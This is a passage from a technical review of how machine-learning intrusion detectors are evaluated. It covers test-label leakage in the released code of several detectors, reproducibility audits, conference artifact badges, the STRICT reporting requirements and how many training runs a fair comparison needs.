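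Differences between dataset versions can cause large shortfalls. D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2023), in *Castles Built on Sand*, tested 17 datasets of network traffic and malware with rules that each make a single comparison on one feature. When they removed features that revealed the correct label from the UNSW-NB15 traffic dataset, the AUROC of the best rules fell by about 0.1. They say the problem goes unnoticed in nearly all papers that use this dataset. Researchers who use the corrected version may therefore report lower scores for older detectors because they were more careful than the original researchers.

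Labels can matter even more. On CADETS, MAGIC's released model has a precision of 0.944 with ThreaTrace's labels and 0.0006 with Orthrus's, for the same alerts. Moon and colleagues split this 1,600-fold drop into two parts. Orthrus's labels mark about 280 times fewer nodes as malicious, which would lower the precision of random alerts by the same factor. The remaining factor of about 5.7 arises because MAGIC's alerts are less concentrated on the nodes Orthrus marks than on those ThreaTrace marks. A later paper could report either figure for MAGIC without having tuned or neglected the model.

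D'hooge and colleagues do share the suspicion that baselines get too little effort. They describe new detectors whose gains are no larger than the variation between runs, and which are often compared with a random forest left at its default settings. They recommend using stronger baselines and spending as much time and computing on tuning them as on tuning the new method.

### Missing information

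Most signs of tuning on the test data are omissions, and omissions are common. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 101 papers from 2019 to 2023. Only 32 reported how much their results varied, out of 83 for which this was relevant. Only 19 of the 101 linked to their code, and 24 did not test on data kept out of training. Only one paper had none of the nine problems the audit looked for. Software defect prediction is a different field from intrusion detection, but its researchers use similar methods and face similar pressures to publish.

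A sign that most papers show is weak evidence of tuning on the test data. For example, about 61% of the relevant papers gave no measure of spread. Suppose that 30% of papers tune on the test data, and that 70% of these omit the spread, compared with 57% of the others (invented figures that match the overall 61%). A missing measure of spread would then raise the probability of tuning from 30% to only about 34%.

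Omissions also have ordinary causes, such as limited space. Destefanis and colleagues found that longer papers tended to give more of the details needed to repeat an experiment (a correlation of 0.42). Journal papers were more complete than conference papers, which usually have page limits. Researchers may also leave out a weakness because they do not know about it. In the 30 security papers that Arp and colleagues reviewed, only 22% of the problems were discussed in the text. When they surveyed the researchers who wrote those papers, agreement with the reviewers' findings averaged 63%, so even experienced reviewers' judgements of a paper are open to dispute.

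Moon and colleagues record an undocumented choice, such as Kairos's cutoffs, as "not established", meaning nobody has shown whether the test labels influenced it. Shepperd and colleagues took a similar view of the inconsistent results they found. They planned to contact the researchers concerned, because a copying error can look the same in a paper as a flawed experiment.

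## Does reproducing a published score show that it is typical?

A reader who still doubts a score after checking the paper can try to reproduce it. Success makes a typing error unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence that the score is typical. If a researcher releases the best of 50 runs, everyone who downloads that run will get its score. How much a successful attempt shows depends on how much of the work the reader redoes from scratch.

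### Rerunning, retraining and testing on new data

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, use definitions from the US National Academies. A result is reproducible if an independent team gets consistent results with the same data, code and computing environment. It is replicable if a study with newly collected data confirms it. They add in a footnote that a reproduction study does not address errors in the code, so faulty code gives the same wrong answer again.

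Running "the same code" for a machine-learning detector can mean loading the model that the researchers released or using their code to train a new one. The two can give different scores, as in the earlier example of a researcher who reports the best of 20 runs with an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

| What the reader does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Loads the released model and scores it on the same test data | 0.893 |
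| Retrains with the same settings and new seeds, same test data | 0.828 to 0.875 |
| Loads the released model and scores it on new attacks of the same kind | 0.847 |
| Retrains and scores on new attacks of the same kind | 0.828 |

Loading the released model reproduces the whole optimised score, including the part due to luck. Retraining removes the 0.019 that came from a lucky seed, but it may not remove the 0.047 that came from luck with the test set. If that luck was specific to one trained model, it disappears and the average is 0.828. If the settings themselves happen to suit these particular attacks, every retrained model benefits and the average stays at 0.875, which is too high no matter how many models are retrained.

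Retraining a detector on the same dataset can reproduce a score that the detector doesn't reach on other datasets. Moon and colleagues tested a version of Velox that turns file paths into vectors by hashing them. The ten models they trained on CADETS E3 all had a perfect or nearly perfect ADP. Ten models trained and tested on THEIA E3 averaged 0.28 (0.14 to 0.42), which is worse than the 0.42 of Velox with word2vec.

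Retraining also has to change the model to show whether a score is typical. In Moon and colleagues' experiments, some linear models used features that did not depend on the seed being varied, so retraining produced copies, and the researchers counted each set of copies once. PIDSMaker's version of OCR-APT has no seed setting, and its five runs on THEIA gave identical results, so they count as one piece of evidence. However, Lu and Yan found that some reruns on graphics processors gave different scores even with the same seed, so a small mismatch does not necessarily mean that the reader made a mistake.

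### What the released code of nine detectors does

Reading the code can show whether a published score was selected using test labels, which reproducing the score does not. Moon and colleagues examined one fixed version of each of nine provenance detectors, quoted the code behind each finding of test-label selection, and ran four of the nine (Flash, MAGIC, ThreaTrace and CAPTAIN) with their own code.

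| Detector | How the code picks the model | How the code sets the alert rule | Test labels used to select? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthrus | Saved checkpoint with the highest Matthews correlation on the test data | Clusters the 20 highest test scores | Yes |
| Velox | Saved checkpoint with the highest test ADP | Highest benign validation score | Yes |
| ThreaTrace | Retrains until test recall exceeds 0.8 and test precision exceeds 0.7 | Fixed probability ratios | Yes |
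| MAGIC | End of training | Threshold that reaches a target recall on the test data | Yes |
| Flash | Keeps all 22 training stages | Alerts when every stage misclassifies the node | No |
| NodLink | Lowest error on benign training data | 80th percentile of benign training scores | No |
| CAPTAIN | Pass 99 | Thresholds learned from benign data | No |
| ProvCTDG | Best result on validation data | Fixed score of 0.5 | No |
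| Kairos | Pass 50 | A fixed cutoff for each day, of unexplained origin | Not established |

The released code for the first four detectors includes the selection, so a reader who runs the whole procedure as published also uses the test labels, probably without noticing, and gets a score that benefits from them. The size of the benefit depends on the detector, as the experiments with Orthrus and Velox showed.

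A "no" in the last column covers only the choices that the code makes, not earlier ones such as the tuning of NodLink's hyperparameters on the DARPA recordings. The ProvCTDG paper reports the best validation result over several runs. This avoids using the test labels, but the result still isn't typical.

Moon and colleagues limit their findings to the versions they inspected, and they describe what the code does without making claims about intent. Only Kairos's developers, or a record of how they chose the daily cutoffs, could show whether the cutoffs came from benign data or from the attacks.

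### MAGIC, a score that reproduces under a different rule

MAGIC is the clearest case of a score that can be reproduced but was not obtained in the way the paper's description suggests. Its released model gives the paper's result on CADETS E3, a precision of 0.944 and a recall of 0.998 with ThreaTrace's labels. The researchers describe a threshold based on the false-positive rate on benign activity, which an operator could set before any attack. Their code instead calculates precision and recall at every possible threshold on the labelled test data, then picks the threshold using a target recall of 0.9976 set specifically for CADETS.

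The recall of 0.998 is therefore an input to the calculation, and only the precision is a result. It is reasonable to calculate how many false alarms MAGIC would raise with the threshold set to catch nearly everything, but no operator could set that threshold in advance.

Two readers could both do the work correctly and still disagree about whether this paper's result is reproducible. One might run the code and get 0.944, while the other might write a new implementation from the paper, set the threshold on benign data and get a different number.

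Moon and colleagues kept MAGIC's threshold fixed in all their comparisons, so they did not measure how far its scores fall with a benign threshold. The nearest evidence is Guerra and colleagues' test on THEIA E3, where MAGIC detected no attack processes with a benign threshold. Their labels cover only processes, so this result isn't a corrected version of MAGIC's published score, but it suggests that the choice of threshold matters a lot.

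Besides the threshold, a rerun would repeat two problems with MAGIC's training data. The data include events recorded after the test period, and the preparation step removes training events that touch nodes labelled as malicious, so training depends on attack labels that a new user wouldn't have. The final score still matches the paper's when these problems are repeated.

### Fourteen more code bases

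Selection on test labels also occurs outside provenance detection. Lu and Yan read the released code for UB-GOLD, the shared benchmark of detectors that flag unusual whole graphs, and for 14 other projects in that field. Eight of the 14 use test labels to choose checkpoints or hyperparameters. Lu and Yan found no such use in five, and for the remaining project they couldn't determine which results the paper reports.

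The UB-GOLD paper discloses only one of two reasons its scores are optimistic. It states that its developers tuned hyperparameters on the test data, and it calls the results upper bounds. It does not mention that the shared training code also keeps whichever checkpoint has the highest test AUROC.

Leaving out the two unclear cases, the audits found test-label selection in 13 of 22 code bases, counting UB-GOLD itself. This is a poor estimate for security research as a whole because neither sample was random, most of Lu and Yan's detectors were built for data such as molecules, and neither audit could cover work without public code. Ten of the 46 candidate methods Lu and Yan surveyed had no released code. Lu and Yan also do not claim that the published numbers came from the code they read, since researchers may release a later version than the one used for the paper.

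In the reproduction check of the 12 UB-GOLD detectors, a detector passed if its AUROC came within five points of the published value on at least two datasets. All 12 passed, but the check used checkpoints selected on test data. At the final checkpoint, the same detectors score 5.12 points lower on average, which is about the whole margin the check allows. The check may therefore be unable to distinguish scores optimised this way from scores that were not.

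A failed reproduction can be more informative. The developers of MUSE, one of the newer detectors, tune part of it on labelled anomalies. Lu and Yan's setting has no such labels outside the test set, so they fixed those choices in advance and got lower scores than the published ones. When they used test labels in place of the missing validation labels, their scores on four of seven datasets came within five points of the published ones. They conclude that using labels to make those choices explains most of the gap. MUSE's developers kept their labels separate from the test data, so their tuning was proper, but a user without labelled anomalies should expect the lower scores.

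### Errors that survive a rerun

Someone who reruns released code can also miss errors in it. In two toxicity datasets, UB-GOLD's loading code picks the wrong class as normal. The detectors train on toxicologically active molecules as normal examples, then have to flag active molecules as anomalies. Lu and Yan left both datasets out of their study, but someone who only reran the benchmark would get its published numbers without learning that the task made no sense.

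Such errors can also lower a detector's score. For four UB-GOLD detectors, the code collects anomaly scores and labels in two separately shuffled passes, so a graph's score can end up beside another graph's label. After Lu and Yan corrected this, the two InfoGraph detectors exceeded their published scores on most datasets, by up to 38 points. Rerunning the uncorrected code would have reproduced the low published scores.

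A rerun would also reproduce Velox's averaging error. The original release and PIDSMaker both contain it, so agreement between the two versions would have looked like independent confirmation.

Rewriting a detector from scratch avoids copying errors from the original code but can add new ones. PIDSMaker's version of ThreaTrace raised an alert on every node because it treats a confident, correct prediction as a sign of an attack, whereas the original code treats it as a sign of normal activity. A reader who saw only the scores from PIDSMaker's version might have concluded that ThreaTrace's published results were inflated.

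### Attempts to reproduce whole groups of papers

Abrar, Shamail and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of Provenance-based Intrusion Detection that uses Deep Learning*, tried to reproduce the results of eight provenance detectors published at leading venues over four years. They found incomplete or broken code, missing documentation, unavailable datasets and unclear experiment descriptions. Bilot quotes their conclusion that "no system is fully reproducible end-to-end". MAGIC's matching score does not contradict this, because loading a finished model skips most of the steps from raw logs to a final score.

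The same difficulties were common across machine learning for security. Olszewski and colleagues examined 744 papers published at the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022, spending at most an hour trying to get each piece of code to work. They found no code for 60% of the papers, and 56% of the code they did find didn't run, so only about 18% of the papers had working code. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), which reuses their data, reports that 20% of the tested repositories produced the published results.

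Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, repeated the exercise on all 2,009 papers from four smaller conferences between 2013 and 2023, covering many kinds of security research. They found code or data for 579 papers (29%) and could run 35% of these. More than a third of those that ran needed small edits first. Only 3.9% of the papers had code that reproduced their results, even though the standard was lenient. It accepted any result within 10% of the published one and included papers for which they could check only some of the claims.

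A margin of 10% is a reasonable allowance for different hardware, but it can make the verdict on a detector depend on luck. Moon and colleagues retrained MAGIC, ThreaTrace and Flash 20 times in all, with Flash on two recordings. If 10% means a tenth of the released model's precision, only eight of the 20 retrained models fall within the margin, and none of the five ThreaTrace models does. Loading the released models reproduces the number every time, but a reader who retrained once would match it less than half the time.

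Older work on industrial systems had more success reproducing published results. *IPAL* (2021), a paper about a common format for the messages that industrial machines exchange, describes rebuilding eight intrusion detectors on that format. Seven reproduced the published results, two of them exactly. The eighth could not be checked against its published results because the evaluation data were unavailable, but the rebuilt version matched the original code on another dataset. The researchers usually needed the original code, and the dataset alone was rarely enough.

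These rates measure how often researchers shared working materials, so neither a high nor a low rate shows how common tuning is. Careful researchers may leave out a configuration file, and researchers who selected everything on the test data may release flawless code.

### What conference reviewers check

Several security conferences now ask a committee to examine the artifacts behind accepted papers, meaning their code, data and models. WiSec and ACSAC began doing so in 2017, USENIX Security in 2020 and ACM CCS in 2023. The committees award up to three badges, which show that the materials are available online, that the code works with little modification, and that an independent team reproduced the paper's claims.

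Code review is voluntary and normally happens after the conference has accepted the paper. The committee that checks the code doesn't advise the paper's reviewers, so a failed check doesn't lead to rejection. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, object that the badges for working code establish only that it can produce results. Researchers could submit a working program while the paper reports numbers from another, more favourable run. They report that a panel at a 2023 workshop on operating systems thought this kind of review should aim to make code available and reusable, not to match exact numbers.

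The review does seem to improve the code it covers. Olszewski and colleagues found in 2023 that reviewed artifacts worked more often than others, although the leading conferences as a whole showed no significant rise in available code after review was introduced. Among the smaller conferences, ACSAC's committee reviewed over 90% of the artifacts, and those were more likely to run, but WiSec did about as well as two conferences with no committee. Researchers with tidy code may be more willing to submit it for review, which could account for part of the difference.

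The reviewers' instructions for Velox show what the third badge can and can't cover. Bilot and colleagues supply the trained weights and a tuned configuration, because training can take several days. Reviewers run a script and compare the resulting ADP with the best ADP in the paper. A second experiment trains the detector five times to confirm that the scores vary widely, and Bilot and colleagues describe exact reproduction as "very unlikely". The instructions are honest, and reviewers who followed them could fairly certify both the best score and the wide variation.

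A reviewer can complete those steps without asking how the researchers chose the checkpoint or the tuned settings. The first experiment confirms that a model with the reported score exists. The script gives the same score whether or not the reviewer knows that this checkpoint had the highest test ADP. The second experiment comes closer to the typical result, but it also uses the tuned configuration, and reviewers look at the spread of the scores, not at how far the average falls below the best.

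Someone who only loads a finished model can't tell whether its checkpoint was chosen on validation attacks or on the test data. The *Reproducibility Artifacts for "Theseus"* (2026) include the exact checkpoints behind the reported metrics, so that others can skip building the graphs and training. Guerra and colleagues later evaluated Theseus with checkpoints chosen on validation attacks, which is more careful than choosing them on the test data.

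A badge is also limited evidence that others can use the code for something new. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* examined 97 artifacts from two conferences, all with the highest badge. It found considerable room for improvement, according to ISI's *Even verified cybersecurity research artifacts can be hard to reuse* (2026), a summary from the institute that published the study. This is a practical obstacle for anyone who wants to test a detector on an unfamiliar machine, because they have to retrain it on other logs and the code may work only with the recordings in the paper.

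## Which reporting rules have been proposed, and what does each prevent?

Several groups have proposed rules for what researchers should do and disclose. Arp and colleagues explain how to avoid each of the ten mistakes in their review. Guerra and colleagues apply one protocol to every detector they test, and PIDSMaker supplies shared tools for tuning detectors and repeating runs. The most detailed list is STRICT, six reporting requirements that Moon and colleagues drew up for provenance detectors. They present these requirements as established principles and judge their own study by them.

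| Requirement | What a paper has to report | Mistake it prevents | Does their own study comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict labels | The items scored and the version of the labels, with a hit only where the alerted item itself carries an attack label | Credit for attack items that raised no alert | Yes |
| Top-B budgets | Results among the B highest-ranked items, with B fixed in advance, separately from results at the alert threshold | Treating a good ranking as a usable list of alerts | Yes |
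| Replicated members | The number of trained models, their mean, an uncertainty interval, and the lowest and highest scores | Presenting a lucky run as typical | Yes, in the main comparison |
| Independent selection | How the researchers chose the checkpoint, hyperparameters and threshold, without test labels | Selection inflation | Partly |
| Chronological splits | Training data that come before validation data, and validation before test, with the time to the first alert for each attack | Learning from the future | Partly |
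| Transparent scores | Every item's anomaly score from every model, with labels and settings | Results that nobody can recalculate | Partly |

Moon and colleagues inherited two of the three shortfalls. They took their hyperparameters and training lengths from PIDSMaker, whose source for them is unknown. They also used the usual split of CADETS E3, which puts some days that follow an attack in the training data. The third shortfall comes from their own release, which lets outsiders recompute thresholds only for the four configurations with forty models.

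The verdicts on the six requirements are not added into a total, because a study that uses test labels to pick its checkpoint cannot claim a score independent of those labels, however well it does on the other five.

### Keeping test labels out of every choice

Arp and colleagues advise researchers to set the test data aside early in data collection and use them only for the final evaluation. They think this is enough to keep the test data from influencing the choice of hyperparameters and thresholds. Other leaks are harder to stop. Researchers often compute word weights or embeddings (numerical versions of text) over the whole dataset before splitting it, so the training inputs already reflect the test data. New methods also build on what earlier ones revealed about public datasets. Arp and colleagues therefore recommend adding experiments on more recent data, which for provenance detectors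 would mean data newer than those from DARPA's 2018 and 2019 exercises.

Setting data aside relies on researchers' self-restraint. A stricter option is to withhold the test labels. Lu and Yan note that the labels for MVTec AD 2, a benchmark for finding defects in photographs of manufactured objects, are kept on an evaluation server. Without the labels, researchers cannot search thousands of thresholds for the best F1 or compare checkpoints at will. They could still submit many versions and pick the one with the best score, so the benchmark also needs a limit on submissions. The labels for the DARPA recordings are already public, so applying this rule there would require staging new attacks.

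STRICT requires researchers to state, before testing, how they will choose the checkpoint, hyperparameters and threshold, and which data each choice may use. They may use labelled validation attacks if they say so and keep them separate from the test data. Moon and colleagues do not prescribe a checkpoint rule, but they add a check on the detector's inputs, prompted by the averaging error in Velox. Even when the declared procedure is sound, the code can give the model information that, according to the paper, it lacks. They also reserved two recordings, FIVEDIRECTIONS E3 and TRACE E3, for a single preregistered test.

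Guerra and colleagues also restrict their main comparison to datasets that have process labels made by a shared procedure, a public audit of recording errors, and enough attacks at different times to set some aside for validation. Four E3 recordings qualify. The team excludes the E5 recordings because it knows of no public audit of the labels in use. It excludes OpTC because that dataset's labels follow a different scheme and the dataset has no independent attacks for validation.

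1. Reserve the last part of the recording for the test.
2. Draw the training and validation data from the earlier part.
3. Choose each model's checkpoint by its average precision on the validation attacks.
4. Set the threshold at the highest score among benign validation items.
5. Repeat with five seeds and report the mean and standard deviation.

The second step departs from STRICT, so the protocol of Guerra and colleagues would meet the requirement on chronological splits only in part. After they removed faulty stretches, putting all the training data before all the validation data would sometimes have left too few validation attacks or discarded useful benign history. The test period still comes last, and that order matters most for a claim about future attacks.

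Guerra and colleagues' scores are what a team could expect if it had a few labelled attacks to choose a checkpoint with, while Moon and colleagues' scores at the final training pass suit a team that has none. Both methods avoid selection on test labels, but a paper that compared a detector scored the first way with one scored the second way would be unfair to the detector scored at the final pass.

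### Printing optimised and typical results side by side

Lu and Yan list several benchmarks that report more than one score for the same method, so that an optimised score is not the only one given.

- BOND, a benchmark for finding unusual nodes in graphs, reports both the expected and the best performance over a grid of hyperparameters.
- GADBench, which also covers anomalies in graphs, reports results with and without tuning.
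- DomainBed, which tests whether image models work on kinds of picture they were not trained on, treats the selection rule as part of the method. It reports scores selected on the test domain separately, as an "oracle".

The hypothetical detector with four learning rates had a best ADP of 0.82 on the test data. A paper following BOND would report 0.82 next to the average over the four rates, about 0.60. A paper following DomainBed would report 0.61, from the rate chosen on validation data, and list 0.82 in a separate column marked as an oracle. Both formats let a reader see how much the result depends on tuning.

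Labelling a score as an upper bound works only if the label is complete and later papers repeat it. UB-GOLD's label did not mention the choice of checkpoint, and later papers have reused its results as baselines. A researcher who copies such a score into a new table may well omit the label, so that an optimised score appears alongside typical ones.

Upper bounds can still identify the strongest detectors. In Lu and Yan's tests, SIGNET and CVTGAD were the top two under every checkpoint rule. The order of the other detectors changed with the rule, the hyperparameters and the seed, so a table of upper bounds alone would not have reliably shown which detector came third.

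### Equal tuning budgets, and what the tuning maximises

Arp and colleagues recommend including, as baselines, simple models and methods that do not learn. They also suggest using software that searches for a good model automatically, because the model it finds can set a minimum that any new detector should beat. They say little about how much to tune the baselines.

Bilot and colleagues address that gap in PIDSMaker. They recommend tuning every system in a comparison, including the baselines, with the same protocol, and they provide a ready-made hyperparameter search for each detector. The framework stores the output of each processing stage, so a run with a new learning rate does not rebuild the graph or the text features. This makes baselines easier to tune.

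An equal tuning budget does not make a comparison fair if the search maximises a test score. PIDSMaker's *Hyperparameter Tuning* guide tells users to sort the finished runs by their "desired metric" and copy the best run's settings into a file for that dataset. It has no rule against sorting by a test score, and PIDSMaker computes its detection measures on the test data, so a user who sorts by ADP or precision is selecting with test labels. PIDSMaker also supports Bayesian search, which uses earlier results to choose the next trial and could fit the settings to the test attacks more closely than a fixed grid would.

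Moon and colleagues found that the framework's shared code uses test labels to select checkpoints, even for detectors whose original code did not use them. A researcher who follows the advice on equal tuning can therefore use the test labels twice, once to choose the settings and once to choose the checkpoint. The comparison then treats all the detectors alike, but every score is optimised.

That finding applies to the version of PIDSMaker that Moon and colleagues inspected. Its developers still maintain the framework, so anyone using it should check how their copy picks a checkpoint. They can also record the results at several checkpoints and apply a label-free rule afterwards, as Moon and colleagues did.

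A useful declaration of tuning effort would list, for each detector, the number of configurations tried, the range of each setting and the measure used to choose the best configuration. Without the measure, "we tuned all systems equally" could describe either a fair comparison or one in which eight detectors were fitted to the same three attacks.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Under STRICT, researchers should state which sources of randomness they varied, because two papers could each report "five runs" and measure different kinds of variation. In PIDSMaker, a user chooses the stage from which each repeat starts. If the repeats start at the training of the network, they all share the same text features, and the reported spread leaves out any variation from word2vec. Moon and colleagues did the reverse in their forty-model experiments, varying the word2vec seed and fixing the training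 seed.

Moon and colleagues aim for at least five models per configuration. With fewer than ten, they report the observed range instead of an interval, which would be unreliable with so few scores. They do not set a minimum for every study, and they warn that enough runs to estimate one detector's mean precisely may be too few to show that it beats another.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) is the usual reference for comparisons. It recommends estimating the probability that one method beats another when both are rerun with every source of randomness varied, including the data split. Fregonara and colleagues, who followed this advice, give the recommended minimum as 30 paired runs.

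A standard formula, due to the statistician Gottfried Noether, shows where a number near 30 comes from. Let p be the probability that a random run of detector A scores higher than a random run of detector B, so p = 0.5 means that they are equally good. To keep the risk of declaring a false winner at 5%, and the risk of missing a real one also at 5%, each detector needs about

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² / (6 × (p − 0.5)²)

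runs.

| Probability that A beats B in one run each | Runs needed for each detector |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 29 |
| 0.70 | 46 |
| 0.60 | 181 |

Thirty runs are enough to tell two detectors apart when the better one wins about three times out of four. Five runs, the default in PIDSMaker, are enough only when the detectors' scores barely overlap.

Orthrus and Velox are harder to compare on CADETS. Their label-free means differ by 0.10, and the published intervals imply standard deviations of about 0.21 and 0.27. If the scores were normally distributed, Orthrus would score higher in about 62% of single-run comparisons, and by the formula, roughly 130 models of each would be needed. Velox's scores are probably too skewed for 130 to be more than a rough estimate, but even forty models per detector, far more than most papers train, would be well short of it.

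More runs also do not make up for a small number of attacks. Forty Orthrus models on CADETS are all tested on the same three attacks, so the interval around their mean score can be narrow even though the score on a fourth attack is unknown.

### Alert limits and thresholds fixed in advance

Arp and colleagues advise choosing measures that match how people will use the detector, rather than one measure for all of security. For rare attacks, they favour precision and recall. If the test set contains an unrealistically large share of attacks, precision is misleading, so they suggest the Matthews correlation coefficient. They also recommend calculating AUROC only up to a false-positive rate that an operator could tolerate.

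Their test on Android malware shows how much the choice of metric matters. They trained the DREBIN detector on harmless apps from Google's store, first with malware from Chinese app stores and then with malware from Google's store. The second task is harder because the detector cannot succeed by recognising which store an app came from. Accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.980, but recall fell from 0.964 to 0.846.

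The top-B requirement in STRICT accounts for how many items an analyst can read. Researchers choose a few values of B in advance (Moon and colleagues used 10, 100 and 1,000) and report the precision and the share of attacks found among the B top-ranked items. They also report how far down the ranking an analyst would have to go to find every attack. ADP can hide whether a detector ranks attacks high enough for an analyst to reach them. On CLEARSCOPE E3, Kairos had a higher mean ADP than Orthrus, 0.154 against 0.120, yet all ten Orthrus models placed the attack within the first 100 nodes and only four of the five Kairos models did. Neither gap is large enough to settle which detector is better, but a team that reads 100 nodes would want to know how often the attack appears among them.

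Tied scores and omitted nodes can both distort such a count. When many nodes have the same score, the order among them is arbitrary. For one configuration on THEIA that sees only each node's type, the average depth needed to reach every attack ranged from 24 to 46,639, depending on how ties were broken. STRICT therefore calls for a tie-breaking rule that does not use labels. Researchers also have to say which items they scored. On THEIA, the detector R-CAID left out 25 of the 118 labelled attack nodes, so its results are not comparable with those of detectors that ranked all of them.

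A top-B list uses scores from the whole test period, so it is not a forecast of daily alerts. Moon and colleagues ask for separate results at the detector's own threshold and, where the data have usable timestamps, a test of an alert policy that processes the period in chronological order. Guerra and colleagues' fixed threshold serves the same purpose.

### Disputed labels, released scores and conference policy

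The proposals conflict over uncertain labels. Arp and colleagues say researchers must not remove items with uncertain labels from the test data, because the remaining items are then easier or less representative than real activity. Guerra and colleagues do remove some. They trace forward from the start of an attack and backward from its final effects, and label a process as part of the attack if both traces reach it. They exclude from scoring any process that only the forward trace reaches, because DARPA's reports are too coarse to show whether it took part.

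There is a case for excluding those processes, because counting them as benign would penalise a detector for flagging something the attacker touched, and counting them as malicious would reward it for noise. But an operator's detector will score them all, and someone will have to look at the alerts. The strict-labels requirement does not settle whether to exclude them, but it does oblige researchers to say which items they left out. Publishing the number of alerts on those items would take little work.

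If researchers release every model's score for every item, a reader can recalculate ADP, try another threshold or apply different labels without training anything. Moon and colleagues put their scores on Hugging Face and stored digital fingerprints of the files in the Zenodo archive, so that readers can detect later changes. They say these records are enough to check the requirements on labels, budgets, repeated runs and released scores. Checking the selection rule and the order of the data also requires the source code and settings, and even those may not show how anyone chose a default learning rate.

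Conference policy has changed mainly on sharing code and data. In 2025, USENIX Security, one of the four leading security conferences, began to expect authors to share both by default and to explain exceptions. Sharing makes selection on test labels easier to find, as Moon and colleagues showed by reading released code, but the policy does not forbid it. To prevent it, reviewers would need researchers to state directly which data they used to choose each setting.

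### Objections to the rules

The most practical objection is the amount of computing required. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 small models in about 8,000 hours on graphics processors, or roughly 13 minutes each, but training a provenance detector can take days. Searching PIDSMaker's eight sample settings with five seeds each, for eight detectors on thirteen datasets, would take 4,160 runs. Searching with one seed and then training the chosen setting five more times would take 1,352. The single-seed search is more likely to pick a setting that got lucky, but the five fresh runs will show that setting's ordinary performance, provided the search did not use the test data.

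Several of the rules take almost no extra work. A researcher who already trains a model can save its checkpoints and compute the label-free score as well as the optimised one. Declaring a threshold rule in advance takes a sentence. Bilot and colleagues found that one large server could run up to four Orthrus experiments at once without noticeable slowdown. A group that can manage only one run can say so, and under STRICT the verdict on its run-to-run variation is then "not established". This seems fairer than rejecting the paper, though it leaves the reader without a typical result.

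A more serious objection to validation-only selection is that it requires suitable validation data, which a dataset may not have. Guerra and colleagues had this problem with ATLASv2, a collection of attacks on two Windows machines. Each machine has a single period with attacks, and the attacks share much of their malicious code, so none could serve as independent validation data. They fixed one configuration for both machines, trained Theseus for 300 passes and Velox for 12, kept the last checkpoint, and set the threshold from benign training scores. They reported the results as supporting evidence only. A model tends to fit its training data better than new data, so thresholds set this way are probably too low and would cause extra false alarms.

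Label-free rules for choosing among models may not help much either. Lu and Yan cite an evaluation in which rules that judge each model by itself did not significantly beat a random choice, and rules that look for agreement among models did not beat a standard detector at its default settings. So the rules cannot guarantee a good detector for a team without labelled attacks. They are meant to produce a score that such a team has some chance of matching. Bilot and colleagues suggest that future detectors could learn from a few labelled attacks, which might make training more stable, but a team would have to obtain those attacks.

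Fregonara and colleagues propose that researchers who cannot avoid tuning on the test data should tune every method the same way and disclose it. Disclosure alone seems too weak a standard for provenance detectors. If the test labels were used only to pick a checkpoint or a threshold, researchers can get the label-free score from the same trained model and have little reason to omit it. Disclosure is more defensible when someone else had already fitted the hyperparameters to the same recordings. A paper can then at least state that the origin of the hyperparameters is unknown and report how many configurations its own researchers tried.

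### One result before and after

Suppose a paper reports Orthrus's performance in the common way:

> Orthrus achieves an ADP of 0.53 on CADETS E3.

The figure is the mean from Moon and colleagues' forty models, with each checkpoint chosen by its test ADP. A paper that reported the best single run could print a higher one. Under the rules, the same experiment reads more like this:

> We trained Orthrus 40 times on CADETS E3, varying the word2vec seed and keeping the training seed fixed. The mean ADP was 0.28 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.35) at the last of 12 training passes, and 0.30 when we chose the pass by error on benign validation data. We counted a node as detected only if it carries an attack label in the Orthrus list. On average, about 7 of the 100 top-ranked nodes were attack nodes, and an analyst would need to read about 1,200 nodes to reach all three attacks. Choosing each model's pass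 with the test labels would raise the mean ADP to 0.53, which is an upper bound. The hyperparameters are PIDSMaker's, and we do not know how its developers chose them. Some training days follow an attack, so these results describe ranking after the fact, not detection of future attacks.

The longer, one-paragraph version should also give the lowest and highest of the forty scores, the number of nodes scored and the number of alerts at a preset threshold. A reader should be able to work these out from Moon and colleagues' public files for this configuration.

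Reporting the mean difference with its interval also changes comparisons between detectors. "Orthrus outperforms Velox on CADETS, with an ADP of 0.28 against 0.18" becomes "Orthrus's mean ADP was 0.10 higher over 40 models each, with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 0.21". Because the interval extends down to roughly 0, a security team would have good reason to try both.
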